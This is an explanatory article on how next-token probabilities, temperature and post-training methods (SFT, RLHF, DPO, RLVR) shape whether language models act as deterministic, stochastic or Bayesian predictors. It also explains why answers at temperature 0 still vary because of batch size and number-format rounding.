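# Are Large Language Models Deterministic, Stochastic or Bayesian Predictors After Post-Training?

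## How a language model produces text, and what post-training changes

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a given text. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it is good at predicting text from the web and other large collections. The result is called a base model. In post-training, they adjust the weights again, using selected answers, human preferences or automatic checks, so that the model answers questions and follows instructions. Well-known assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are post-trained models.

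Large language models are variously described as deterministic, stochastic or Bayesian. A deterministic model is a fixed mathematical function that gives the same output for the same input. A stochastic model produces random samples, so the same question can get a different answer each time. A Bayesian model starts from prior expectations and revises them in light of evidence, using Bayes' rule from probability theory. All three descriptions have some basis in how the systems work, but they often refer to different parts of the process, and post-training does not affect every part equally.

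### One step of generation

A tokenizer, a small program that runs before the network, cuts the input into tokens: words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. The network processes the whole sequence and ends in a layer that gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a number that the operator sets, then

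pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The exponential makes every probability positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. The resulting list is the next-token distribution.

Take a toy model with only three tokens in its vocabulary, and suppose that after the words "For breakfast she had" it gives "toast" a score of 2, "eggs" 1 and "soup" 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so toast gets 7.39/11.11, or 66.5%. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the scores and sharpens the distribution, and a higher one flattens it. Entropy puts a number on the spread:

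H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy, measured here in nats, is 0 when one token has all the probability. With three tokens, its maximum is ln 3 (about 1.10), reached when all three are equally likely.

| Temperature | toast | eggs | soup | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 1.02 |

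(The formula would divide by zero at temperature 0, so by convention that setting means always taking the top token.)

The program then uses a random number generator to draw one token from the distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end of the answer.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and an answer y with tokens y₁ to yₙ,

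p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If each token in a 200-token answer has a 90% chance, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion. So even a model that gives a high probability to one token at every step will hardly ever write the same long answer twice at temperature 1.

Taking the top token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. If A has two equally likely continuations, each full answer through A has probability 0.30. If B has a continuation with probability 0.9, that answer has probability 0.36, but a model running at temperature 0 never produces it because it picks A first. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes generation in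 reinforcement learning terms, where the text so far is a state, the next token is an action, and each action determines the next state. An unlikely token drawn early can change the rest of the answer.

### What pretraining minimises

Pretraining fits the weights by minimising log loss. At each position in the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the toy example, the loss is 0.41 if the text continues with "toast" and 2.41 if it continues with "soup".

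The average log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. Suppose that, across many texts with this opening, toast follows 66.5% of the time, eggs 24.5% and soup 9%. A model with those probabilities has an average loss of 0.83, the entropy of the distribution. A model with 98% on toast and 1% on each of the others also ranks toast first, but its average loss is 1.56. Pretraining thus pushes a model to keep its probabilities spread out wherever the text varies. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) calls this task "distribution estimation". It contrasts this with "response prediction", where the aim is one best output, and argues that a model's probabilities can refer to texts, to good responses or to events in the world.

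A base model does little but continue a text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It began with George W. Bush, moved on to the governor of Florida, and then produced what look like scraps of web pages, including a note on which weekday 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI post-trained from Llama 3.1, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

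### What the post-training methods reward

Zhao and colleagues sort post-training methods by where the training text comes from. Off-policy methods use text written by people, other models or earlier versions of the same model. On-policy methods use answers that the current model has just generated, together with feedback on them. On-policy training depends on random sampling, because if the model always gave the same answer to a prompt, there would be no different answers to compare.

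Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pairs prompts with selected answers and applies the same log loss as pretraining. Lambert explains that trainers mask the prompt so that only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. SFT therefore rewards the model for assigning high probability to the exact tokens of the reference answer. People or other models usually write those answers, so the method is off-policy. SFT is still distribution estimation, but the distribution is now curated, and Wagner and Abend point out that its builders include only helpful responses. Rejection sampling falls between off-policy and on-policy training. The model itself generates perhaps 10 to 30 candidates per prompt, a scoring model ranks them, and SFT runs on the best.

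In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers so that the chance of answer a beating answer b is σ(rₐ − r_b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of beating it. In the last stage, which is on-policy, the language model generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores each whole answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. The method used for OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), became the standard. Lambert reports that it used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Wagner and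 Abend note that, without any other term, the reward would be highest for a model that put all its probability on the single top-scoring answer. Developers commonly add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from the same kind of comparisons and does without a separate reward model. For a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r, it measures how far the model p has moved from a frozen copy p₀ of its starting point:

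loss = −ln σ( β [ ln(p(c)/p₀(c)) − ln(p(r)/p₀(r)) ] )

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, and it falls as the gap grows. If the chosen answer's probability halves while the rejected answer's falls to a quarter, the gap is ln 2 and the loss goes down. Lambert reports that both probabilities often fall in practice, and that the freed probability may go to answers outside the training data, though nobody understands the exact effect well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presented the method as a replacement for reinforcement learning on preferences, and *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that DPO avoids generating new answers during training. Standard DPO is therefore off-policy. Some of the pairs may contain answers that the model wrote before the DPO stage began, and many practitioners loosely call such data on-policy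 too.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tülu 3* (2024), a program replaces human judgement. It compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known result, or runs tests on code, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The model samples several answers to each problem, training adjusts its weights to make the correct ones more likely, and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds of passes over the same problems. RLVR is on-policy, and in its simplest form the reward depends only on whether the result is correct, not on how the model reached it. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) calls these rewards "deterministic" in yet another sense of the word, meaning that the same answer always earns the same reward.

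GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this, scores each answer against the others in its group, as *WildTrace* (2026) describes. If 4 of 16 sampled answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. If all 16 are correct, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Lambert lists several teams that keep only problems the starting model solves some of the time, for instance in 20% to 80% of attempts. Several teams have also dropped the KL penalty at this stage. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes RLVR as the method of choice for eliciting reasoning, and reports that it has spread to tasks where a grader uses a written rubric and can only partly check an answer.

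Most released models go through several of these stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces the stages of Olmo 3, an open family of models. The "Think" version went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then RLVR on about 105,000 prompts. The "RL-Zero" versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Lambert describes a further step that ends the training of some large models of 2026. Developers train separate specialist models, nine of them for Kimi K3, and merge them by on-policy distillation, in which one student model generates answers and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities. A result about one post-trained model may well not hold for another with a different recipe.

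### What the three words can refer to

People use "deterministic", "stochastic" and "Bayesian" to describe at least five different things, and a word that fits one of them may not fit another.

An ordinary language model computes next-token probabilities with fixed formulas, so the same weights and the same text yield the same probabilities. This is true of both base and post-trained models. In this sense the model is deterministic, at least in theory. In practice, hardware rounds numbers and may round them differently from run to run.

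The sampler draws tokens at random at any temperature above 0, but not at temperature 0. The operator sets the temperature when running the model. Post-training changes the probabilities the sampler uses and does not change how the sampler works.

The spread of answers to one prompt depends on both the model's distribution and the sampler. At temperature 1, a post-trained model may answer 56 to "What is 7 × 8?" in every one of a thousand runs, even though the sampler is random. To measure the spread, one has to sample repeatedly (Karouzos and colleagues take 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6) and decide which answers count as the same. "56" and "The result is 56" are different strings with the same meaning. Wagner and Abend handle this by mapping each string to the outcome it refers to and adding up the probabilities of all strings with the same outcome.

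The training objective can favour a spread of answers or a single one. With the breakfast frequencies above, log loss is lowest for a model that assigns toast a probability of 66.5%. If the objective is instead a reward of 1 for each correct guess, a model that samples in proportion to the frequencies is right 51% of the time, while one that always answers "toast" is right 66.5% of the time. This reward therefore favours a fixed answer even though the breakfasts vary. When a reward includes a KL penalty, the optimum has the form of a prior multiplied by evidence, so "Bayesian" is also a useful description here.

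When a user puts examples or observations into the prompt, the model's probabilities shift without any training, so its weights stay the same. Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far they should shift. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observations under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 80% of the time, and the prompt reports three heads in a row, the rule gives a probability of about 80% that the coin is biased and 74% that the next toss is heads. A model is Bayesian in this sense if its next-token probabilities stay close to the rule's results as observations accumulate. The test applies to the probabilities before any token is drawn, so a deterministic computation can pass it. Raising the temperature can make the probabilities deviate from the rule even though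 the weights haven't changed.

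## What a model's probabilities are probabilities of

Suppose a model is given the text "The coin landed on" and assigns "heads" a probability of 70%. That number could be an estimate of how often writers continue such a sentence with "heads", or of how often the coin really lands that way. It could also have little to do with either, and only reflect how strongly training has favoured "heads" as a reply. The same 70% can be right under one interpretation and wrong under another. Wagner and Abend argue that researchers often confuse these interpretations, and fault a model for missing a target it wasn't trained to meet.

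### Text, events and responses

A model's probabilities can be estimates of text frequency. Some process, in this case everyone who writes, produces output y after input x with probability p_S(y | x), which Wagner and Abend call the source distribution. Distribution estimation means using samples from that process to learn a function p_θ(y | x) that is as close to p_S as possible. An ideal estimator matches p_S exactly, including any oddities and biases in how people write.

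Event probability involves a different distribution, the target p_T(y | x), because what people write isn't a representative sample of what happens. Wagner and Abend cite a finding by Paik and colleagues (2021) that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention a banana's colour when it is yellow. A model could match the frequency of "green banana" in English and still be badly wrong about how often bananas are green. Estimating p_T from samples of p_S is called target distribution estimation, and it requires some knowledge of how the two distributions differ.

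The goal of response prediction is to find a function f that maps each input to a single best response, usually so as to make as few mistakes as possible. One way to build f is to estimate the distribution of outputs and then apply a rule that picks one. If the estimator is ideal and the rule picks the most probable output, f is the Bayes optimal classifier, and no other predictor has a lower error rate. This classifier is deterministic, however varied the original data were, and despite its name it needn't revise any beliefs in light of evidence.

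The prompt partly decides which reading applies. Given the bare words "Paris is the capital of", a model continues a text. If the user rewrites this as "Q: What country is Paris the capital of? A:", the natural continuation is somebody's reply, and a few solved examples about Madrid and Washington make that even clearer. In each case the user can compute the probability of "France" from the next-token distributions. The user can also ask the model to write out a probability for every option, although nothing in the computation then forces the written numbers to add up to 100%. Wagner and Abend match the readings to training and prompting roughly like this:

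| What the user wants | Task | Suitable training | Where to find the probability | Text the training needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text frequency | Distribution estimation | Pretraining | Next-token probabilities of a plain continuation | Ordinary language |
| Best response | Response prediction | SFT and preference training | Next-token probabilities of a reply to an instruction, with or without solved examples | Replies by someone trying to be right |
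| Event probability | Target distribution estimation | SFT and preference training | A probability written in the answer | Data that helps the model reason from texts to events |

A plain continuation can also give event probabilities, but only if the training text faithfully reports every outcome, which is rare outside toy settings.

The distinction changes how one reads some published results. Hu and Levy (2023) gave models the opening "The keys to the cabinet" and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are". They also put the opening inside a question that asked which word was most likely to come next. They assumed that a perfect model would give the same probabilities in both cases, but found that the models' probabilities differed. Wagner and Abend reply that even a perfect model's probabilities should differ. If "are" follows these words in 60% of texts, a perfect model should give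 it a probability of 60% when continuing the text, but close to 100% when answering the question, because "are" is the correct answer.

Guessing an outcome is different from estimating its probability. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon studied the entropy of English by having people guess the next letter of a text and counting the guesses they needed to get it right. A good player names the most likely letter first whether its chance is 30% or 90%. The guesses reveal a ranking but not the probabilities, so the game gave Shannon upper and lower bounds on the entropy instead of a direct estimate.

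### A coin that lands heads 70% of the time

Wagner and Abend's running example is a biased coin. Let it land heads 70% of the time, and let a model put probability q on "heads" and draw its guess at random. The guess is right when coin and model both come up heads or both come up tails:

accuracy = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

Accuracy rises linearly with q, so q = 1 is best. A model that outputs "heads" as often as the coin lands heads (q = 0.7) is right 58% of the time (49% from heads plus 9% from tails), compared with 70% for a model that always outputs "heads".

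Log loss gives a different answer. Its average on this coin is

loss = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

and it reaches its minimum at exactly q = 0.7.

| Probability on heads (q) | Correct guesses | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 58% | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 69.6% | 1.39 |
| 0.999 | 69.96% | 2.07 |
| 1 | 70% | infinite |

Raising q from 0.99 to 0.999 increases accuracy by about a third of a percentage point and adds 0.68 to the loss. At q = 1, a single tails makes the loss infinite.

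A model that always answers "heads" may still be right about the coin's chance of heads. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and three models guess the result of each flip. The first puts 70% on "heads" in its next-token distribution but runs at temperature 0, so it always answers "heads". The second runs at temperature 1 and puts 99.9% on "heads", but writes "70%" when the user asks for the coin's chance of heads. The third differs from the second only in writing "99%" when asked. The three would be nearly impossible to tell apart from a thousand guesses, though only the third is wrong about the coin. All three would also give the same guesses for a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, so guesses alone can't show what probability, if any, they are based on.

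### The case for saying "probably"

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus, then at the company Conjecture, compared two models from OpenAI: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus described how the instruction-following model often put more than 99% on a single token even in answers to open-ended questions, and asked whether it still made sense to think of its outputs as "probabilities". (The post first blamed RLHF. A later correction reported that OpenAI had apparently used some other method on this model.)

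One reply to the post argued that developers should often want a narrow output. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true, and the model's probability for it is 80%. A model that samples its verdict tells one user in five "no", even though the claim is probably true. A model that always answers "yes" avoids this, but its users can't distinguish the claim from one that is 99% certain. According to the reply, the model should answer "probably" every time.

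Suppose a user who acts on the claim gains 1 if it is true and loses 10 if it is false. At an 80% chance of truth, acting has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so the user should not act. The answer "probably" gives the user a reason not to act, whereas a user who takes "yes" at face value will act and lose on average. The model that says "probably" has zero entropy over its answers, yet it conveys more of its uncertainty than the model that samples, because every user sees the uncertainty stated in the answer.

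This only works if the model can use "probably" correctly. The same reply conceded that text-davinci-002 wasn't good enough to do that and would more likely have answered "yes" every time. With a base model, a user could instead read the confidence from the token probabilities. That may no longer be possible with a model trained to settle on one answer.

Wagner and Abend reach much the same position from their definitions. They discuss two models asked for a man's date of birth. One gives a date without qualification, and the other gives the same date with a statement of doubt. If the aim is accuracy, both should produce that date every time unless they have a better candidate. The doubt belongs in the wording, and the probability of generating the date needn't match the probability that it is correct. Wagner and Abend therefore reject the conclusion of Yona and colleagues (2024), who found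 mismatches between the decisiveness of models' wording and their generation probabilities, and judged that models express their uncertainty poorly. Wagner and Abend similarly object that a theorem by Kalai and Vempala (2024), which gives a minimum rate of false statements for calibrated models, assumes that calibration is the right goal for generated text.

Training for accuracy alone doesn't require calibrated token probabilities, but this doesn't tell us what a trained model's probabilities are like. Maximizing accuracy would push q to 1 on every question with a best answer, whereas real training usually stops well before that, often with a KL penalty pulling the other way. So a post-trained model might still put more probability on answers that are more likely to be right, but one has to measure whether it does.

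### Uses that need the spread

Saying "probably" doesn't help when the user wants different outputs rather than a description of how they differ, as in fiction. Wagner and Abend class story writing as distribution estimation because a good continuation is one that a person might have written, and there are very many of those. They cite Holtzman and colleagues (2020), who found that text generated by maximizing likelihood tends to be poor, and Meister and colleagues (2022), who later attributed this to the text being predictable and carrying much less information than human writing. In janus's account, each sample from a base model described a different world consistent with the prompt, while the instruction-following model gave almost no probability to most continuations that would have made sense.

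*mode collapse*, a reference page on Gwern.net, lists some of the damage to creative work. Outputs start to sound the same, and some models steer unrhymed poems towards rhyming.

If a user who is brainstorming has a 10% chance of liking any one idea, ten independent ideas give a 65% chance of at least one that they like (1 − 0.9¹⁰), while ten copies of the same idea still give 10%. Programs that sample many solutions to a problem and keep the best one rely on the same effect. According to the Gwern.net page, narrowing makes the temperature setting useless for this kind of search. That is too strong as a general rule. RLVR often comes after SFT and DPO and needs varied answers to learn anything, so some useful variety must survive those stages, at least on the problems that RLVR learns from.

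Simulated survey respondents are the harder case because people disagree about what the model should do. Wagner and Abend use the question "Is Earth flat or round?" and a 2022 survey of American adults, in which roughly 80% said round, 10% said flat and 10% were unsure. One model could answer in those proportions. Another could always reply that most people believe the Earth is round, that the science supports them, and that a minority believes otherwise. The first model would serve someone who wants to know the shape of the Earth badly, because it would say the Earth is flat in one conversation out of ten. Wagner and Abend therefore object to the ideal that Sorensen and colleagues (2024) call distributional pluralism, in which a model's answers follow the distribution of views in a population. They cite Lake and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF models move away from this and towards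 combining the relevant views in one response.

But a pollster needs the first model. If a thousand simulated Americans all give the same balanced summary, the poll has failed. The pollster could ask the model to write down the percentages instead, which may work well for one question. But a survey with 20 yes-or-no questions has 2²⁰ possible sets of answers, just over a million, and no model can usefully write out a percentage for each. Drawing samples is the practical way to find out how the answers are correlated, for example whether people who doubt the Moon landings also doubt vaccines. Wagner and Abend accept that words are poorly suited to describing a complicated distribution. Their objection is much weaker when the user has asked for a simulated population than when the user has asked for the truth.

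Even an accurate simulation of people's opinions wouldn't give the probability that an opinion is correct. Suppose 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. About 60% of them will give the right answer, but the majority will be right about 98% of the time, so the share of votes greatly understates the probability that the majority is right. If they all learned the same mistake from the same source, the vote could be nearly worthless as evidence. Getting from the share of votes to the probability that an answer is correct therefore requires assumptions about how accurate and independent the voters are.

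### Whose text the model predicts

People who work with base models often describe them as simulators. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) traces this view to janus (2022) and Shanahan and colleagues (2023). On this view, a base model has no particular identity or opinions of its own. It can continue the text of any character found in its training data, and the prompt narrows down which one is writing. If the prompt is the start of a flat-earther's letter, the model should continue it as a flat-earther would, so a false sentence can be an excellent prediction.

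The probability of a continuation y after a prompt x then combines uncertainty about the writer with uncertainty about what that writer will put down:

p(y | x) = Σ_w p(w | x) × p(y | x, w)

where w runs over the possible writers. Wagner and Abend's analysis of the coin fits this form. If the prompt makes clear that the writer watched the toss and reports honestly, "heads" should get 70%. If the writer didn't see the toss, knows how the coin is biased and has to guess, "heads" should get 100%. Now suppose the prompt leaves both possibilities equally likely. The correct prediction is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1, or 85%, and this matches neither the coin nor the answer a sensible guesser would give.

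Wagner and Abend apply Bayes' rule to the choice between such writers, or more exactly between ways of answering, with the prompt as the evidence. Suppose a question-and-answer layout is nine times as common with guessers as with witnesses. Then the layout alone raises the probability of the guesser from 50% to 90%, and the probability of "heads" from 85% to 97%. Solved examples in a prompt act as evidence in the same way. RLHF, in their account, changes the prior. If training has made the guesser 99 times as likely as the witness, the probability of "heads" is 99.7% even when the prompt contains no hints.

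So a very narrow distribution can be a correct prediction of text, and log loss alone could produce one, given enough text by guessers. Wagner and Abend note, though, that people tend to add some randomness even when always picking the likelier side would serve them better, so a model of human guesses should give "tails" some probability. This scheme describes an ideal predictor and isn't evidence that a network contains a list of writers and weighs them.

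Post-training makes it harder to say whose writing the model is predicting. In pretraining, someone else has already written the document, so the next word exists and the model's probability for it can be too high or too low. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still has a text to predict, which is the reference answer. Reinforcement learning supplies only a reward, so there is no reference text to predict.

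The same is true whenever a finished model writes a reply. If it gives "toast" a probability of 66.5% at some step, and the sampler runs at temperature 1, then "toast" will come up in 66.5% of runs that reach that step. This would hold for any weights, because the probabilities determine the frequencies. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy, meaning the probabilities with which a system takes its possible actions. "Policy" is a better word here than "prediction", because a policy can be good or bad for some purpose but can't be inaccurate in the way a weather forecast can.

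Defenders of the simulator view can reply that post-training picks out one character, the Assistant, and that the model still predicts what this character would write. But the Assistant does not exist outside the training that defined it, so there is no independent record of its words to check the predictions against. We can check whether a reply is in character or fits the developer's description of the Assistant, but these tests are looser than checking whether a forecast came true. Asvin G. and Lindsey propose that post-trained models move from simulation towards what they call enaction, in which a model's outputs are actions that shape its own later inputs. Among other evidence, they report that these models' predictions are much more certain when they continue their own text than when they continue text by other models. This fits their proposal but does not settle the matter, because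 the character a simulator was trained on most might also be the easiest for it to predict.

A post-trained model can still be right or wrong about many things. If it writes that the coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, anyone can check by tossing the coin a few hundred times. It can even be wrong about its own text, if the claim covers more than the next token. A model that opens a reply with "There are two reasons" is making a claim about text it hasn't written yet, and it may go on to give three.

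## Why the same prompt can give different answers

The same prompt can give different answers because of random sampling or rounding. At any temperature above 0, the sampler draws tokens at random, so two runs can produce different tokens. At temperature 0, the sampler always picks the token with the highest score, but the scores can differ slightly between runs because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation. These small differences change which token is picked only when the top two tokens have almost the same score.

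### Random draws and seeds

Samplers normally use pseudorandom numbers. A formula turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. To draw a token, a sampler can lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and see where the next number in the sequence falls. In the breakfast example, toast covers 0 to 0.665, eggs cover 0.665 to 0.910, and soup covers the rest, so a draw of 0.40 gives toast. If the seed and the probabilities are fixed, the answer will be the same every time, even at temperature 1.

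Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee the same answer if the model's probabilities change between runs. Suppose the seed produces a draw of 0.6645. That draw selects "toast" if the model gives "toast" a probability of 66.5%, but if another run computes 66.4%, the same draw selects "eggs".

### Why the order of addition matters

Many servers run language models in BF16, a 16-bit number format so coarse that neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.0078 apart. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show what this does to a sum of three numbers:

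(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1, which rounds to 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1 + 0.0027, which rounds to 1

Adding the two small numbers first gives a sum large enough to round the total up to the next available value. Adding each to the 1 separately loses both to rounding. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer spacing between values, both orders give the same result for these three numbers, though order can still change the result of other sums.

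A language model's scores come from many sums, some with thousands of terms, and the chips that run it (usually GPUs) divide the work among many cores. When the model computes next-token probabilities, the order of operations doesn't normally depend on which core finishes first. A common explanation for varying answers is that it does, with each core's result added as soon as it is ready, and Yuan and colleagues give a version of this. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab disputed that explanation in September 2025 in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which describes running one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU and getting the same result down to the last bit every time.

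The lab attributes the differences to batch size instead. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can do a whole sum by itself. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and adds up the partial results. This changes the order of addition, so a prompt's scores can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment, though not on the content of their prompts.

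Whether this server is deterministic depends on what counts as its input. Given the full set of requests in every batch, it always produces the same outputs. But each user controls only one request, and the load from other users changes unpredictably. Yuan and colleagues' experiments can't settle the disagreement about races, because they vary the batch size, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU, any of which can change the order of addition without a race.

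### Eighty answers at temperature 0

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large post-trained model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model generated 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. They split at token 103, where 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, but the model was then continuing two different texts, so its later probabilities could differ by far more than a rounding error. The 8 "New York City" answers can account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so at least 72 came from later splits among the other 992.

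The lab then replaced the standard kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, with "batch-invariant" ones, which add the terms of each sum in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. The new kernels were slower, however. In a separate test with a smaller model, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with its default settings, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the lab improved one kernel. The lab warns that results may still change with a different GPU or software version.

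### The price of identical answers

Two widely used open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced SGLang's mode, which builds on the Thinking Machines kernels. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labels its mode a beta, and operators have to switch it on themselves. The vLLM mode originally required Nvidia's H- or B-series GPUs, but now also works on some older Nvidia models and on AMD and Intel hardware.

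Yang, In and Zhang (2025) ran an early outside check of vLLM's code for a university seminar report, *Batch-invariance*. They tried several small models on the first version, and none was batch-invariant on their machines. They didn't test the model the developers had used, and the vLLM project has since published a long list of models it has checked.

Speed is probably the main reason operators don't leave deterministic modes on all the time. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling 11 requests, only one of which needed a deterministic answer. The whole batch had to go through the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74%.

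Several projects from 2026 try to avoid this slowdown. LLM-42 generates text with the fast kernels and then verifies every token. *MarginGate* (2026) verifies a token only when the leading candidates' scores are close, since rounding is unlikely to overturn a large lead. CoRun keeps most of the fast kernels and pads the batches, because most of these kernels give a token the same result at any position in a batch of a given shape. *Detent* (2026) reports a median response time about 1.1 times that of ordinary serving. Even when the load stayed within each system's capacity, vLLM's own deterministic mode took at least twice as long as Detent on one workload, and SGLang's did on another. These figures come from the developers of the competing methods, so independent results could be less favourable.

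### Reasoning models and number formats

Yuan and colleagues tested four post-trained models at temperature 0. Two were ordinary instruction-following models, and two were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before the answer. DeepSeek made the reasoning models by supervised fine-tuning on text from its larger R1 model. The researchers ran each model in 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. The table gives BF16 results for two sets of maths problems, AIME'24 and MATH500. "SD" is the standard deviation across the 12 setups.

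| Model | Type | Accuracy SD, AIME'24 (points) | Accuracy SD, MATH500 (points) | Answer length SD, AIME'24 (tokens) | MATH500 problems with differing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 9.2 | 1.0 | 9,190 | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 4.6 | 1.6 | 9,349 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction | 1.7 | 0.8 | 211 | 90.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction | 1.9 | 0.9 | 119 | 77.6% |

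The 9-point figure is large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single changed answer moves accuracy by 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the reasoning models' accuracy varied by only 1.0 to 1.6 points, although nearly every output differed somewhere. Many flipped tokens change the wording but not the final answer.

In one of the paper's examples, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The six-point lead in the first run corresponds to a difference of only 0.125 between the two tokens' scores. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart, so if the scores lay in that range, a single rounding step would explain the change. Coarse rounding can also give two tokens exactly the same score, in which case the program needs a rule for breaking the tie, such as choosing the token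 that comes first in the vocabulary.

Higher-precision arithmetic removes most of the variation. With FP32, the share of MATH500 problems with differing outputs fell to between 1.8% and 9.2%, depending on the model. Running everything in FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits before each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) proposes a correction that uses fewer resources and brings the outputs of servers with different number formats closer together, but doesn't guarantee that they match.

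Rounding also affects random sampling. Yuan and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0.7 and found that average accuracy still varied somewhat between setups, usually more in BF16 than in FP32. There were exceptions on AIME'24, which they attribute to its small number of problems.

### Does post-training make answers more repeatable?

Post-training could make rounding change answers less often or more often. If it sharpens the next-token distribution (the next section covers how much it does), the top token will more often be much more likely than the second, so rounding will change fewer tokens. But post-training for reasoning also makes answers much longer, so there are more tokens that rounding could change.

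Suppose rounding changes one token in 1,000 on average. A 200-token answer then has an 18% chance of containing at least one changed token. Suppose a reasoning model is ten times as stable, with one change in 10,000 tokens, but writes 10,000 tokens. Its chance of at least one change is higher, at 63%, because its answer is 50 times as long.

Yuan and colleagues' data partly support this explanation. In BF16, the top token's probability varied across setups with a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, and the variation was similar in both types of model. So noisier arithmetic doesn't explain why the reasoning models were less repeatable. In FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16, outputs differed on 86% to 88% of MATH500 problems for the reasoning models and on 36% to 38% for the others. Yet the first difference came later in the reasoning models, at token 395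 or 463 on average, compared with 268 or 285. One would expect differences to be more frequent but start later if much of the extra variation came from longer outputs.

Output length is probably only part of the explanation. Yuan and colleagues also found that the two most likely tokens often had very similar probabilities in the reasoning models, the opposite of what a general sharpening would produce. The comparison between reasoning models and the others is imperfect, though, because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048.

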